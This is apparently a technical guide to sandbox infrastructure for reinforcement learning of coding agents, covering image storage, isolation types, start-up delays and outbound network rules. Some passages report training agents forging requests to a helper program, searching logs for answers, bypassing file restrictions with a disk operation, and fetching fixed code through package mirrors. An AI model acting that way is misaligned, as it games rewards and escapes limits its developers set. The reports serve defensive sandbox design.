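Tasks that compile large programs or run heavy computations need bigger sandboxes. The tasks in the *TideSand* tests requested up to 16 processors and 16 GB each, and every AlgoTune task requested 8 processors and 16 GB. At 8 vCPUs and 16 GiB each, the running example's 64 sandboxes would need 512 vCPUs and 1 TiB of memory before grading. The 8-GPU server has room for only 20 of them, so the other 44 would have to run on other machines or wait. Memory limits also matter more for these tasks. In Anthropic's tests, compiling a large program was among the tasks that gained most from spare memory.

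Overcommitting memory helps less with browser and desktop tasks. A coding sandbox uses almost no memory between commands, but a browser keeps its pages and processes in memory while the model generates its next action, and a desktop keeps a whole graphical system running. If each desktop constantly held 4 GiB, 64 of them would occupy 256 GiB, and placing more of them on a machine would save no memory.

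DeepSeek uses microVMs for some of this work. For Android and tasks that need graphics, it uses full virtual machines, which have the highest overhead of its sandbox types. Its published usage measurements cover only containers and microVMs, so the 5% figure may not apply to a full desktop. To size a desktop sandbox, a planner can start one, leave it idle for a few minutes and then have a script operate it. Memory use at idle gives the smallest safe request, and peak use while the script runs gives a first estimate of the limit.

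## Storing and delivering the task environments

A machine can have enough processors and memory for 64 sandboxes and still start them slowly, because it usually needs each task's image on its local disk first. An image often takes up several gigabytes, and a training set can contain thousands of tasks.

### Layers, registries and caches

Container software builds a task image from a list of instructions, such as to install a library or copy in a repository. Each instruction that changes files produces a layer, which holds only those changes. The layers form a stack, and changing one means rebuilding every layer above it. Images built on the same lower layers can share them, so a machine needs only one copy of each.

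A registry is a server that holds finished images. Before starting a sandbox, a machine downloads compressed copies of the layers it doesn't already have and unpacks them onto its disk. They stay cached there until the disk fills up. Each sandbox gets its own thin writable layer on top of the image, so eight sandboxes can use one copy without affecting each other.

Building images from source during a run is slow and can give inconsistent results. *RepoForge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei project that builds coding tasks and trains a model on them, reports an average of 537 seconds per image with the standard tools. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs AI benchmarks, found that most SWE-bench build scripts do not fix the versions of the libraries they install, so images built on different days may differ. It could not build 4 of the 2,294 images.

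It is safer to build the images once, keep them in a registry and request each one by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents. Images can also be requested by tag, but a tag is a name that someone can later move to a different image. At Amazon, a machine that requests an image by tag must also check with the registry, even if it already has a copy.

### How much space the datasets need

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, compare the image storage of several sets of coding tasks:

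| Dataset | Tasks | Repositories | Image storage | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 605 GB | 1.2 GB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 128 | 295 GB | 5.9 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | 40 | 100 GB | 1.6 MB |

SWE-smith has 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym but needs a twentieth of the space, mainly because it has far fewer images. It takes 295 GB for 128 repositories, or about 2.3 GB per image, which is not much smaller than SWE-Gym's images. SWE-smith uses a language model to put new bugs into working code, so hundreds of tasks can start from one image and differ only in the bug. SWE-Mirror saves space in the same way by recreating bugs from one repository in another.

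SWE-Gym and SWE-bench use real bugs from different points in each project's history, and an older version of the code may need older libraries. A team that uses real bugs therefore has to store more images or work out which images can share layers.

### Why the same images have several sizes

SWE-bench Verified takes up 605 GB in the table, but Epoch AI gives 189 GiB for the original images and 30 GiB for its own versions of them. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) For the full SWE-bench, the authors of the benchmark reported 2,000 GB, and Epoch got three other figures:

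| What the total includes | Full SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| The size of every image, added up | 3,129 GiB |
| Each shared layer counted once | 684 GiB |
| Each shared layer counted once, after Epoch's changes | 67 GiB |

The 605 GB figure probably adds up the full size of every image, counting shared layers each time they appear. It works out to 1.2 GB per task, close to the compressed size of about 1.3 GB that Yan and colleagues report for each of three whole images from the same dataset. A registry or machine that stores shared layers only once needs much less space.

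Epoch saved the rest of the space mainly by moving instructions to lower layers. The 850 tasks from Django, a web framework, used 12 shared lower images, but each task's top layer contained its own copy of the project's full version history. In one typical image, the history took up 291 MB of a 330 MB layer. Downloading the history in the shared lower image instead cut the top layer to 40 MB. A similar change cut the top layer of an image for Matplotlib, a plotting library, from 1.9 GB to 110 MB.

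The model still gets the same libraries and tools, so this reordering doesn't exclude any tasks. A team that builds its own images should try it first. Epoch also questions whether the images should include the full history, because a model might find the real fix among the later commits.

### When a cache helps

Amazon's training runs are well suited to caching because each run used only 24 to 88 task images, and in one campaign about 80% of repeat requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous request.

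The sandboxes at DeepSeek are much more varied. In one week, the containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, each with a task's repository and its own libraries. Including those for microVMs, the files totaled more than 130 TB. Huang and colleagues tested their system on machines with 3.4 to 5.8 TB of local storage, so each could hold at most about 4% of the week's files. Within a single job, the median container image served only three sandboxes. A machine that cached these files locally would have to delete most of them before they were used again.

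Yan and colleagues measured how much a missing image delays sandbox creation, using SWE-Gym images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB compressed. The median creation time was 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds when it had to download it.

The real difference is probably larger. Some machines without the image already had some of its layers, and the analysis left out 359 sandboxes with longer downloads because they had no grading records. For individual images, the difference between the medians ranged from 6 to 141 seconds. Time limits for starting a sandbox have to allow for this extra download time. When the team checked 280 tasks with a 120-second limit that included the download, nine ended without a grading result.

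### When 64 sandboxes start together

In the running example, each step has eight tasks, and each task's image is used by eight episode sandboxes and eight grading sandboxes. A machine needs to download an image only once for all the sandboxes that use it there, even if no task repeats during the run.

Suppose an image is 2 GB compressed and 6 GB unpacked, the registry can send 10 gigabits (1.25 GB) per second, and each machine can write 2 GB per second to disk. If none of the images are cached, the 64 episode sandboxes need the following:

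| Situation | Total download | Download time | Disk writes per machine | Write time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 different images, one server | 128 GB | 102 s | 384 GB | 192 s |
| Running example, 8 images, one server | 16 GB | 13 s | 48 GB | 24 s |
| Running example on 4 machines, each using all 8 images | 64 GB | 51 s | 48 GB | 24 s |

Downloading and unpacking overlap, so the start-up delay is at least the longer of the two times. Decompression also needs processor time, which could lengthen the delay further.

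With four machines, the team could run all eight attempts at a task on the same machine. Each machine would then need only two images, and the total download would fall back to 16 GB. But if a task's test suite needed a lot of memory, all the sandboxes running it would be on one machine. Amazon's cluster, which was much larger, had trouble assigning network addresses when too many sandboxes started on the machines that already had their image.

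A simpler approach is to fix the task order beforehand and download the next step's eight images during the current step. Huang and colleagues object that this makes the downloads earlier but no smaller, so they still slow the sandboxes already running. The slowdown matters on machines with thousands of sandboxes, but on one server, 48 GB of writes spread over a step of several minutes is a small load.

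### Trimming and merging images

RepoForge reduces storage in two ways. It starts from a very small base image and installs only what the task needs, leaving out unused packages, compilers and tools. It also tries running one image's tasks on another image with similar libraries. If all the tests still pass, it keeps only the second image, and it repeats this until it can't merge any more images.

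Chen, Zhao and colleagues report that storage fell from 1.4 GB to 0.102 GB per task. Their 7,304 tasks share 937 images, or about eight tasks per image. If 0.102 GB is the total divided by the number of tasks, the average image is about 0.8 GB. Sharing images between tasks would then have reduced storage per task by a factor of nearly eight, and trimming the images would have reduced it by a further factor of less than two.

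The comparison is also biased towards RepoForge, because the 1.4 GB figure is for SWE-bench Verified, a different set of tasks, and appears to count shared layers more than once. Epoch's images for SWE-bench Verified need only about 64 MB per task and keep all the tools.

Trimming works poorly for tasks where the model may need a tool that the tests don't use. The tests show that a known solution still works, but when a model tries to compile an extension or run a debugger, the program it needs may be missing. Merging fails when tasks need conflicting library versions, so those tasks keep separate images. The project lists languages beyond Python as future work, although its grading software already handles some C++.

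RepoForge also makes one copy of its tools available to all the containers, a change that doesn't have that drawback. Some other training set-ups add a server program to every image, which takes another 4 to 10 GB per image.

### Cached Python environments in place of containers

Many Python tasks don't need their own copy of an operating system. For each task, SWE-MiniSandbox prepares a Python virtual environment, a folder of typically about 100 MB that holds the task's libraries and relies on a shared copy of Python. It checks that the task's tests pass with the known solution, then stores the environment and the repository as compressed archives.

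To start a sandbox, it does the following:

1. Create a private directory and a mount namespace, which gives the sandbox its own view of the file system.
2. Make the necessary system folders and the shared copy of Python available inside the directory.
3. Unpack the repository and the virtual environment there, keeping the original paths because the environment depends on them.
4. Use the Linux command `chroot` to make the private directory the top of the file system, so that the model's commands cannot reach files outside it.

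This cut storage from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for SWE-smith and from 605 GB to 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified. Only about 20,000 of SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks worked with the default installation commands, and the team dropped the rest. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch's container images are about a third the size of these archives, probably because the archives for similar tasks don't share files. Saving storage is therefore a weak reason on its own to give up containers.

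The stronger result is the preparation time, which fell from about 89 seconds to 24 with 128 environments in parallel, while models trained about equally well. A separate test varied the number of environments:

| Environments in parallel | GPU machines | Containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 67 s | 11 s |
| 128 | 1 | 87 s | 20 s |
| 256 | 1 | 124 s | 116 s |
| 256 | 2 | 114 s | 21 s |

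When 256 environments ran on one machine, they competed for the disk and processors. This removed nearly all of the advantage, and the rollout took longer than with containers (551 seconds against 431). Adding a second machine restored the advantage, but the containers apparently stayed on one separate server in both cases, so the last row is not an equal comparison.

That server had only 32 cores, which probably explains much of the 89 seconds. Amazon's median of 4.1 seconds with a cached image came from sandboxes spread over many larger machines. In another Amazon test, 1,024 sandboxes using the same uncached image were all ready within 33 seconds on 40 machines.

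#### The limit on parallel unpacking

SWE-MiniSandbox unpacks two archives for every sandbox, so disk speed limits how many sandboxes can start at once. If unpacking task j uses b_j MB per second and the disk can handle B, the software has to keep

b₁ + b₂ + … + b_C ≤ B

where C is the number of tasks unpacking at the same time. Yuan and colleagues set B to 2,000 MB per second. SWE-MiniSandbox's *Installation* guide divides this into 40 slots of 50 MB per second. If all 64 sandboxes in the running example started together, 40 could unpack immediately and the other 24 would wait for a slot. The guide recommends a fast solid-state disk and 128 sandboxes per machine.

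#### Tasks that still need a container

The method works only on Linux and isn't suitable for tasks that change the kernel or need a complicated network. A virtual environment isolates only Python packages, so tasks with conflicting system libraries still need containers. The isolation is also weaker than a container's, and Yuan and colleagues advise against using the method for code that may be malicious.

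The team also could not get nine of the ordinary Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified to work, and counted them as passed in its evaluation. Doing the same in training would reward any patch for those tasks, so a team should remove them instead.

The software needs permission to create mounts, which users of many shared clusters do not have. The project's ready-made Docker image has to run in privileged mode, which removes most of a container's protections.

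### Loading files only when a program reads them

Most of the files in an image are never opened during a task. Huang and colleagues measured how much data programs read from a sample of container images:

| Language | Image size | Share read | Data read |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 4.9 GB | 8.7% | 0.43 GB |
| Go | 4.1 GB | 13.3% | 0.55 GB |
| Java | 12.1 GB | 9.2% | 1.11 GB |
| JavaScript | 9.6 GB | 4.2% | 0.40 GB |
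| Python | 6.0 GB | 6.0% | 0.36 GB |

DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform, starts containers without downloading the whole image. It first converts each image to a read-only format that separates the list of files from their contents. The list goes to the local disk of the machine running the container, and the contents stay on storage shared by all the machines. When a program opens a file, the machine fetches the data it needs in large blocks. Anything the sandbox writes goes to the local disk, because the shared storage handles small writes badly.

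Huang and colleagues tested this with 8,192 containers on ten machines. The whole workload took about 35 minutes, the same as when every image was already on the local disks. With full downloads it took over 60 minutes. Disk writes fell from more than 1,600 GB per machine to about 700 GB.

DSec also stores the base image, the task's workspace and tools such as the harness in separate layers, and combines them when a sandbox starts. Updating the harness then requires rebuilding only one layer, whereas it could otherwise require rebuilding every image that contains the harness. The DSec team compared these ready-made layers with unpacking a compressed archive in every sandbox, which is roughly what SWE-MiniSandbox does. The test workload took 45 minutes with the layers and 79 minutes with the archives. Yuan and colleagues name a layered file system as a possible improvement to their own software.

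On-demand loading saves little for a task that reads most of its image, such as one that searches the whole disk, and the first read of any data waits for the network. The container format cannot support tasks that run Docker inside a microVM, so DSec uses a different disk format for them. Full virtual machines, such as those for Android, start from a prepared disk image or a saved state.

The larger obstacle for a small team is the storage system. DeepSeek's has tens of servers, each with 20 solid-state disks of 15 TB. The open-source project Nydus can load files on demand from an ordinary registry, but it needs extra software on the machines, which is why Amazon's team decided against on-demand loading. In the running example, on-demand loading would save at most about 24 seconds per step under the assumptions above, and downloading images a step ahead can hide most of that delay without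 new software.

### Transcripts and checkpoints

A run also produces transcripts, which are the stored trajectories of all its episodes, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model.

Yan and colleagues limited the text after the initial prompt to 16,384 tokens per episode, or 32,768 in two runs. At the higher limit, the running example's 6,400 episodes contain at most 210 million tokens. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 0.84 GB. If the trainer also saves each token's ID and probability, at four bytes each, the total is about 2.5 GB.

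A checkpoint's weights usually take two bytes per parameter. To resume training, a common set-up also needs a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight, which together add 12 bytes per parameter.

| | 8 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the whole run | 2.5 GB | 2.5 GB |
| One checkpoint, weights only | 16 GB | 70 GB |
| One checkpoint for resuming training | 112 GB | 490 GB |
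| Weights every 10 steps, plus resume data for the latest | 256 GB | 1,120 GB |

Checkpoints take up far more space than transcripts. A single copy of the smaller model's weights is more than six times the size of all the transcripts combined. Deleting transcripts saves almost no space, but a team needs them to find out how a model earned its rewards.

Logs take far more space if the harness saves the full input of every model call, because each input repeats the earlier turns. With 100 calls per episode, 0.84 GB of text becomes roughly 42 GB. Command output also needs a limit. At DeepSeek, one agent ran a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output.

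At 2 GB per second, writing the full checkpoint to disk takes about a minute for the smaller model and four minutes for the larger one. If the sandboxes use the same disk, images will unpack more slowly during that time, so it helps to put checkpoints on a separate disk.

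## Choosing a sandbox: start-up time, command delay and isolation

Once a task image is on the machine, the kind of sandbox the team starts from it affects how long an episode waits to run its first command, how much delay each later command adds, and what the model's code can reach or damage.

### What each type isolates

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs use system calls to get files, memory and network connections from it. Sandbox types differ mainly in whether the model's commands share a kernel with other sandboxes.

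A function worker is an already running container that runs short jobs one after another. DeepSeek uses function workers for programming puzzles, compilation and GPU code, which don't need to keep anything between calls. Huang and colleagues describe the cleanup between jobs as best-effort, so traces of one job might remain when the next one starts. For single short Python calls, a team can skip the container. *Sandlock* (2026) confines a process with ordinary Linux features, needs no administrator rights and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds.

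An ordinary container has its own files and processes but shares a kernel with every other container on the machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug that one container can trigger therefore threatens all of them. Amazon's team accepts this risk and runs its models' code with administrator rights in ordinary containers. Yan and colleagues claim no protection against a malicious container on the same machine.

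Even when all the containers on a kernel belong to the same team, an agent in one can accidentally crash the kernel and stop them all. At DeepSeek, an agent searching every file on the system for some text read a special kernel file, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so such a crash doesn't reach the physical machine.

gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, so the model's code has much less contact with the real kernel. In return, system calls are slower and some programs behave differently. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new network connection and an overhead of 20 to 40% when reading files sequentially.

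A microVM uses the processor's virtualization features to keep its own kernel separate from the host. It needs either a physical machine or a cloud machine that can run one virtual machine inside another. A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, such as Android.

| Type | Separation from other sandboxes | Start-up | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function worker | Weak, because jobs reuse it | Already running | Short programs that keep no state |
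| Container | Own files and processes, shared kernel | Seconds on a cluster | Most coding and tool-use tasks |
| gVisor | Second kernel in software | Close to a container's | Coding tasks on machines shared with other work |
| MicroVM | Own kernel | Often under a second | Security tasks, and tasks that run Docker themselves |
| Full virtual machine | Own complete operating system | Slowest | Android, desktops and graphics |

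Stronger isolation does not always mean a slower start. Yan and colleagues timed how long it took to create sandboxes one at a time. Three programs that run containers through Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers on a cluster, took a median of 1.45 to 2.46 seconds. CubeSandbox, which restores microVMs from a snapshot, took 0.08 seconds, but its sandboxes were smaller and a fifth of them needed a retry before the first command worked.

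Part of the containers' start-up time came from the management software. Sandman, for example, waited one second after a container started before checking whether it was ready, and then checked every two seconds. *Tracekit Box* puts the boot time of Firecracker, a common microVM program, in the low hundreds of milliseconds, but a microVM managed by the same software would wait for the same checks.

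No type of isolation protects the sandbox from the model inside it. DeepSeek's agents sent forged requests to the platform's helper program, searched its logs for answers and tried to replace the command shell. When the team restricted access to those files, one agent tried to get around the restriction with a low-level disk operation, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

### How closely gVisor imitates Linux

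Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for agentic training. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the largest published comparison of gVisor with ordinary containers, using 74,379 test cases from ten datasets. In ordinary containers, 86.78% of the test cases passed. In gVisor, 85.18% passed at first and 86.91% passed after the team fixed the problems it found. More than ten of the fixes are now part of gVisor itself.

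One of the bugs would have led to a wrong estimate of the cluster size needed. Under gVisor, a terminal program that ran in every agent's sandbox used 96.6% of a processor core while idle, compared with almost none in an ordinary container.

Although the totals are nearly equal, gVisor still passed about 90 fewer cases than ordinary containers in three of the datasets and about 186 more in four others. gVisor is unlikely to run Linux programs better than Linux does, so many of the extra passes probably came from tests that pass or fail by chance. Tan and colleagues found one test that failed about a third of the time in any environment.

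Reflection, which develops open-weight models, had more trouble with gVisor. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it began with gVisor alone, but a growing share of its tasks, many of which used several containers at once, ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs. Reflection moved these tasks to Kata Containers, which runs each sandbox in a microVM, and kept gVisor for the rest.

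The two accounts are compatible because most of Tencent's datasets consist of repairs to a single repository. On Terminal-Bench, which has more varied command-line tasks, gVisor still failed 2 of 89 cases that ordinary containers passed, the largest remaining gap in the comparison. Before choosing gVisor, a team can run its own tasks' reference solutions in both kinds of sandbox.

### Start-up time against command delay

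Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the time that the sandbox system adds to an episode with S actions:

T = T_create + T_ready + (T_action,1 + … + T_action,S) + T_orchestration

T_create is the time to create the sandbox, and T_ready is the additional time until it can run a command. Each T_action is the time to send one command, run it and return the output. T_orchestration is the time taken by the software that coordinates the sandboxes. The formula excludes the time spent running the model and calculating the reward.

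Start-up happens once, while a delay on each command recurs throughout the episode. Yan and colleagues measured that delay with a command that does nothing, which they ran 30,720 times on each of three systems. The median was 2.0 milliseconds on Sandman, 14.3 on agent-sandbox and 203.5 on OpenSandbox. Combined with the start-up times from their separate test, this gives:

| System | Start-up | Delay per command | Total for 10 actions | Total for 150 actions |
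|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandman | 2.18 s | 2.0 ms | 2.2 s | 2.5 s |
| agent-sandbox | 1.45 s | 14.3 ms | 1.6 s | 3.6 s |
| OpenSandbox | 2.46 s | 203.5 ms | 4.5 s | 33.0 s |

Here the measured start-up and command delays already include the coordination time, and the commands themselves take no time. With 10 actions, start-up takes longer than the total command delay on all three systems. With 150, command delay is 60% of the total time on agent-sandbox and 93% on OpenSandbox. Dividing start-up time by the delay per command gives the number of actions at which total command delay equals start-up time. This is about 12 for OpenSandbox, 100 for agent-sandbox and 1,100 for Sandman.

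All three systems used ordinary containers, so the hundredfold difference in delay came from the software that passes commands to the sandbox and from its configuration. Yan and colleagues built Sandman and tuned it more than the other two systems, and they say their OpenSandbox set-up may not have been optimal. The two tests also used sandboxes of different sizes. A team can repeat the measurement on its own system by timing a few hundred empty commands.

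Real commands take longer than empty ones. Yuan and colleagues measured an average of 0.21 to 0.25 seconds to send and run a command, both in containers and in SWE-MiniSandbox. Adding 12 milliseconds to that would make little difference, but adding 200 would nearly double it.

Commands that hang can take more time than start-up or command delay. In those experiments, episodes run in containers averaged 0.8 to 0.9 commands that reached the 60-second time limit. Each such command takes about twice as long as OpenSandbox's total delay over 150 actions.

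### The Rollout Infrastructure Tax study

Graviet and colleagues applied their formula to four ways of running sandboxes: single containers, a commercial hosted sandbox, containers managed by Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. They ran the same fixed commands on each and repeated every measurement 100 times.

For a minimal command, the cloud virtual machine (the slowest option) took up to 110 times as long to start as the hosted sandbox (the fastest). For a realistic task, which involved downloading a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long, because the task itself took up most of the time.

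Episodes with 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest option and 42.5 seconds on the slowest. Over a million episodes, the 19.1-second difference adds up to about 5,300 hours of sandbox time. Over the 6,400 episodes of the running example, it adds up to 34 hours, spread across 64 sandboxes. If the trainer waits for every episode, the run takes at most about 32 minutes longer.

These times exclude running the model, which usually takes up most of an episode. DeepSeek's median container lasts 17 minutes, so the 19-second gap is about 2% of that. Everyone who wrote the study works for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, so they have an interest in the result. The study also left out improvements that a team running its own sandboxes would normally make, such as copying images to the machines in advance. It is more useful for showing that start-up time is a smaller share of longer episodes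 than for choosing a supplier.

### Ten thousand requests at once

A sandbox that starts quickly on its own may start slowly when many are requested at once, because every request passes through the same cluster services. Yan and colleagues sent 10,000 simultaneous requests from 16 client programs to a cluster of 40 machines. The sandboxes were small and their images were already on the machines.

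| System | Working sandboxes | Time for half | Time for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandman | 10,000 | 116 s | 308 s |
| agent-sandbox, tuned | 10,000 | 198 s | 547 s |
| agent-sandbox, default settings | 1,124 | – | – |
| OpenSandbox, with paced requests | 5,552 | – | – |

CubeSandbox ran on separate machines. In its best run it delivered 8,943 of 9,843 requested microVMs, with a median time of 33 seconds.

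Sandman needed 44% less time than the tuned version of agent-sandbox, but the comparison was uneven. Sandman's clients could together request up to 320 sandboxes per second, while the team capped agent-sandbox at 53, a rate that matched an earlier Sandman result. Most configurations ran only once. In repeated runs without network restrictions, Sandman took 237 to 282 seconds and agent-sandbox took 259 to 301, so the ranges overlapped.

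The settings mattered more than the choice between these two programs. Agent-sandbox delivered only about a ninth of the sandboxes with default settings, but all of them with retries and a limit on the request rate. Reflection creates sandboxes faster than one Kubernetes cluster can handle and spreads them over several.

A run with 64 episodes per step is far below this scale. At 20 requests per second, all 64 requests go out in about three seconds. A small lab therefore has little reason to choose software for how well it handles very large bursts, unless it shares a cluster with teams that cause them.

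How the harness connects to a sandbox can matter more. When Amazon's team sent commands through Kubernetes's built-in routing, the first command took a median of 2.3 seconds to succeed, even in sandboxes that were already running. With a direct network address, it took 0.05 seconds.

### Keeping sandboxes ready in advance

Graviet and colleagues recommend keeping a pool of warm sandboxes, which are already running but idle. Some would have only the basic software loaded, and others would also have a task's repository and libraries. The scheduler would give each episode the sandbox closest to what it needs.

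In Amazon's experiment with grading sandboxes, a pool of warm sandboxes cut the median wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 and served 93 to 96% of gradings immediately. But each warm sandbox could serve only one task image, and many sat idle. Counting all sandboxes, the runs with the pool therefore reserved an average of 2.46 times as many processor hours as those without it.

The runs with the pool reached step 24 about 9% sooner. Most of that gain came from two of the three pairs of runs, in which the run with the pool had an unusually short first step. That step was about 400 seconds shorter than in the run without the pool, far more than the pool could have saved. The experiment did not establish a speed-up in the later steps.

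Amazon's sandbox bill is normally 1.7 to 4.0% of its GPU cost. If the bill rose 2.46-fold, the increase would equal another 2.5 to 6% of GPU cost, and the run would have to finish sooner by roughly that proportion to break even. Discarding unused sandboxes sooner would reduce the bill. The pool kept them for 35 minutes, and simulations based on recorded runs suggest that keeping them for five would halve the idle time and still let the pool serve about 95% of requests immediately.

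Grading sandboxes can also be reused, but resetting the repository does not undo everything the tests changed. Sandman therefore also compares installed packages, system files and running processes with a record of the original state. A new sandbox was needed after only 8 of 64,199 checks on SWE-bench Verified, but after 23.7% of checks on SWE-Gym, often because the tests had rebuilt files. Reuse cut the number of new sandboxes per grading by 29% compared with a single-use pool. But sandboxes sat idle between uses, and creating each one on demand was still the cheapest policy in simulations.

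In the running example, a team that already downloads images a step ahead can get some of the benefit more easily, without a pool, by also starting the next step's 64 sandboxes during the weight update. The sandboxes would then sit idle for a minute or two.

*NitroBox* instead shortens each start. It runs without Docker's central background program, lets sandboxes share files until one makes a change, and drops features meant for machines shared by several customers. The developers report that it creates sandboxes 10.6 times as fast as Docker, resets them 24.6 times as fast and deletes them 19.1 times as fast. With 32 episodes in parallel, training a 32-billion-parameter model took 28.4 hours, down from 40.6, with the same pass rate.

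If that 30% saving came from the sandboxes alone, they must have taken up close to a third of the original training time. Starting sandboxes took a far smaller share of step time in Amazon's traces, so it is reasonable to expect gains like NitroBox's only if profiling shows that Docker is slowing the run.

### Blocking outbound traffic

A sandbox should have no outbound network access unless its task needs it, partly because an agent can use that access to earn a reward without solving the task. Many coding tasks come from public projects, so the answer is often online. DeepSeek's agents scanned the network for reachable package mirrors, fetched GitHub code through a service meant for Go libraries, and installed newer releases of the package they were supposed to repair.

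The other reason is that agents can harm other people's systems, either through their actions or because thousands of sandboxes send requests at once. In 2026, agents in training accessed external systems that their developers had not meant them to use.

Network rules are separate from the type of sandbox, since a microVM with open internet access can reach the same websites as a container. The published systems use three levels of restriction:

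- Amazon's outbound guard blocks all traffic that a sandbox starts, including requests to the cloud service that can hand out a machine's credentials.
- DeepSeek's platform allows listed services for each task, such as Python's package index but not JavaScript's, and can change the list between stages of an episode.
- Reflection's platform can redirect package downloads to its own mirrors or to selected snapshots, and it logs every request by sandbox.

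A snapshot from before the bug was fixed would let the model install libraries without finding the corrected release. But to redirect encrypted traffic, Reflection's software has to decrypt some requests and inspect them, so every sandbox must trust the company's own security certificate. Programs with their own list of trusted certificates need extra set-up, and programs that accept only one particular certificate don't work.

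Amazon also has an inbound guard, which lets only the trainer and the host machine contact a sandbox. Installing both guards raised the median creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. With two sandboxes per episode, this adds at most 3 seconds per step in the running example, or 5 minutes over 100 steps.

Some tasks break without internet access. Yan and colleagues tested the known solutions to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 11 got a different result when outbound traffic was blocked, presumably because their tests contact a website. If such a task stays in the training set, correct patches can receive a reward of 0. Blocking traffic also affects tasks in which the model has to install software or download data. A training team can find the broken tests before training by running each known solution under the planned network rules, and then allow the one service a task needs or drop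 the task.

The isolation rules also need testing. In one check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access could reach the internet, because the software that created them had never installed the guard that blocks outbound traffic. In another, an unrelated program on the cluster could run commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked, so it could have altered files and changed a reward. The current version requires a password-like token for every command.

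Changing the type of sandbox can also weaken the rules on outbound traffic. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Amazon's outbound guard uses. Reflection avoids this problem by using a separate filter that works the same way for gVisor and microVMs.

### Hosted or self-run sandboxes

A hosted service runs sandboxes on its own machines and charges for their use. The team doesn't have to run a cluster, and it can sometimes use microVMs without special hardware of its own. E2B, for example, builds its sandboxes on Firecracker microVMs. However, the team has to work within the service's quotas and features.

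Amazon's team began with AgentCore Code Interpreter, Amazon's own hosted service. At the time, it offered one sandbox size and did not accept custom task images. By default, it allowed 1,000 sandboxes at once and 30 calls per second each for starting sandboxes, stopping them and running commands. The team obtained higher limits for starts and commands, but when many episodes ended together, stop requests reached about 117 per second and episodes timed out. A later campaign needed up to 1,728 episodes running at once.

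The running example would fit within those default quotas. It uses at most 128 sandboxes at once, and starting 64 of them would take just over two seconds. At 30 commands per second, each of the 64 episodes could run a command about every two seconds. The main obstacle would have been the lack of custom images, because a coding task needs its own repository and libraries. A service's image support, call limits and network rules are worth checking before its price.

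A team that runs its own sandboxes needs permissions it may not have. University and national computing clusters typically forbid Docker's background program because it runs with administrator rights. Zhang and colleagues use Singularity there, which runs containers as ordinary user processes, stores each image as a single file and can turn off network access. The model can still install packages as an administrator would, but it has no administrator rights on the machine itself.

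On rented clusters, the cloud provider determines how much of the isolation the team must install. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) compares the Kubernetes services of the three largest providers:

| Provider | Managed isolation beyond ordinary containers | Outbound rules by domain name |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None, so the team installs gVisor or Kata itself | Need extra software or a proxy |
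| Microsoft | Kata microVMs | Available |
| Google | gVisor, with optional warm pools | Available |

Hosted and self-run sandboxes differ most in how much staff work they require. Yan and colleagues list 41 operational cases from running Sandman, including shortages of network addresses and an evaluation that sent requests so fast that it disrupted other teams' jobs. Tencent's engineers used AI agents to sort through thousands of cases in which gVisor and ordinary containers behaved differently, then reviewed more than 100 of them in depth. A hosted service takes over much of this work, but the team still has to connect the service to the harness, watch quotas and handle failed launches.

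For the running example, the simplest self-run choice is ordinary containers on the single GPU server, without Kubernetes, which avoids most of the problems with large clusters. The remaining risk is that code the model runs shares a kernel with the training software, so a kernel crash would stop the whole run. If the rented server allows virtual machines, putting all the containers inside one limits a crash to the sandboxes. If it doesn't, the team can use gVisor, a separate machine without GPUs or a hosted service. Security tasks, in which the model tries out attacks, should not run on the GPU server in ordinary containers. At DeepSeek, an agent crashed the kernel by running attack commands in its own container instead of on the separate target machine they were meant for.

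## Slow episodes and idle GPUs

Even when sandboxes are well sized and start quickly, some episodes take several times as long as others because the model writes more text, takes more turns or waits for a slow test suite. An episode that takes much longer than the others in its batch is a straggler. In synchronous training, every GPU in the run has to wait for it.

### The length of a synchronous step

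Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, write the length of a rollout as

T = max over all episodes i of (T_queue,i + N_i · t · α_i + T_tool,i)

T_queue,i is the total time that the episode's model calls wait for a free place on a GPU. N_i is the number of tokens the model generates, and t is the time per token when a GPU serves only that episode. The factor α_i is the slowdown from sharing the GPU with other episodes. T_tool,i is the time spent running commands, and in a coding run it should also include the time spent starting the sandboxes and grading.

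Here are two episodes with the same speed per turn:

| | Ordinary episode, 30 turns | Straggler, 90 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing, 2 seconds per turn | 60 s | 180 s |
| 500 tokens per turn at 20 ms each, slowed by a factor of 1.5 | 450 s | 1,350 s |
| Commands, 3 seconds per turn | 90 s | 270 s |
| Total | 10 min | 30 min |

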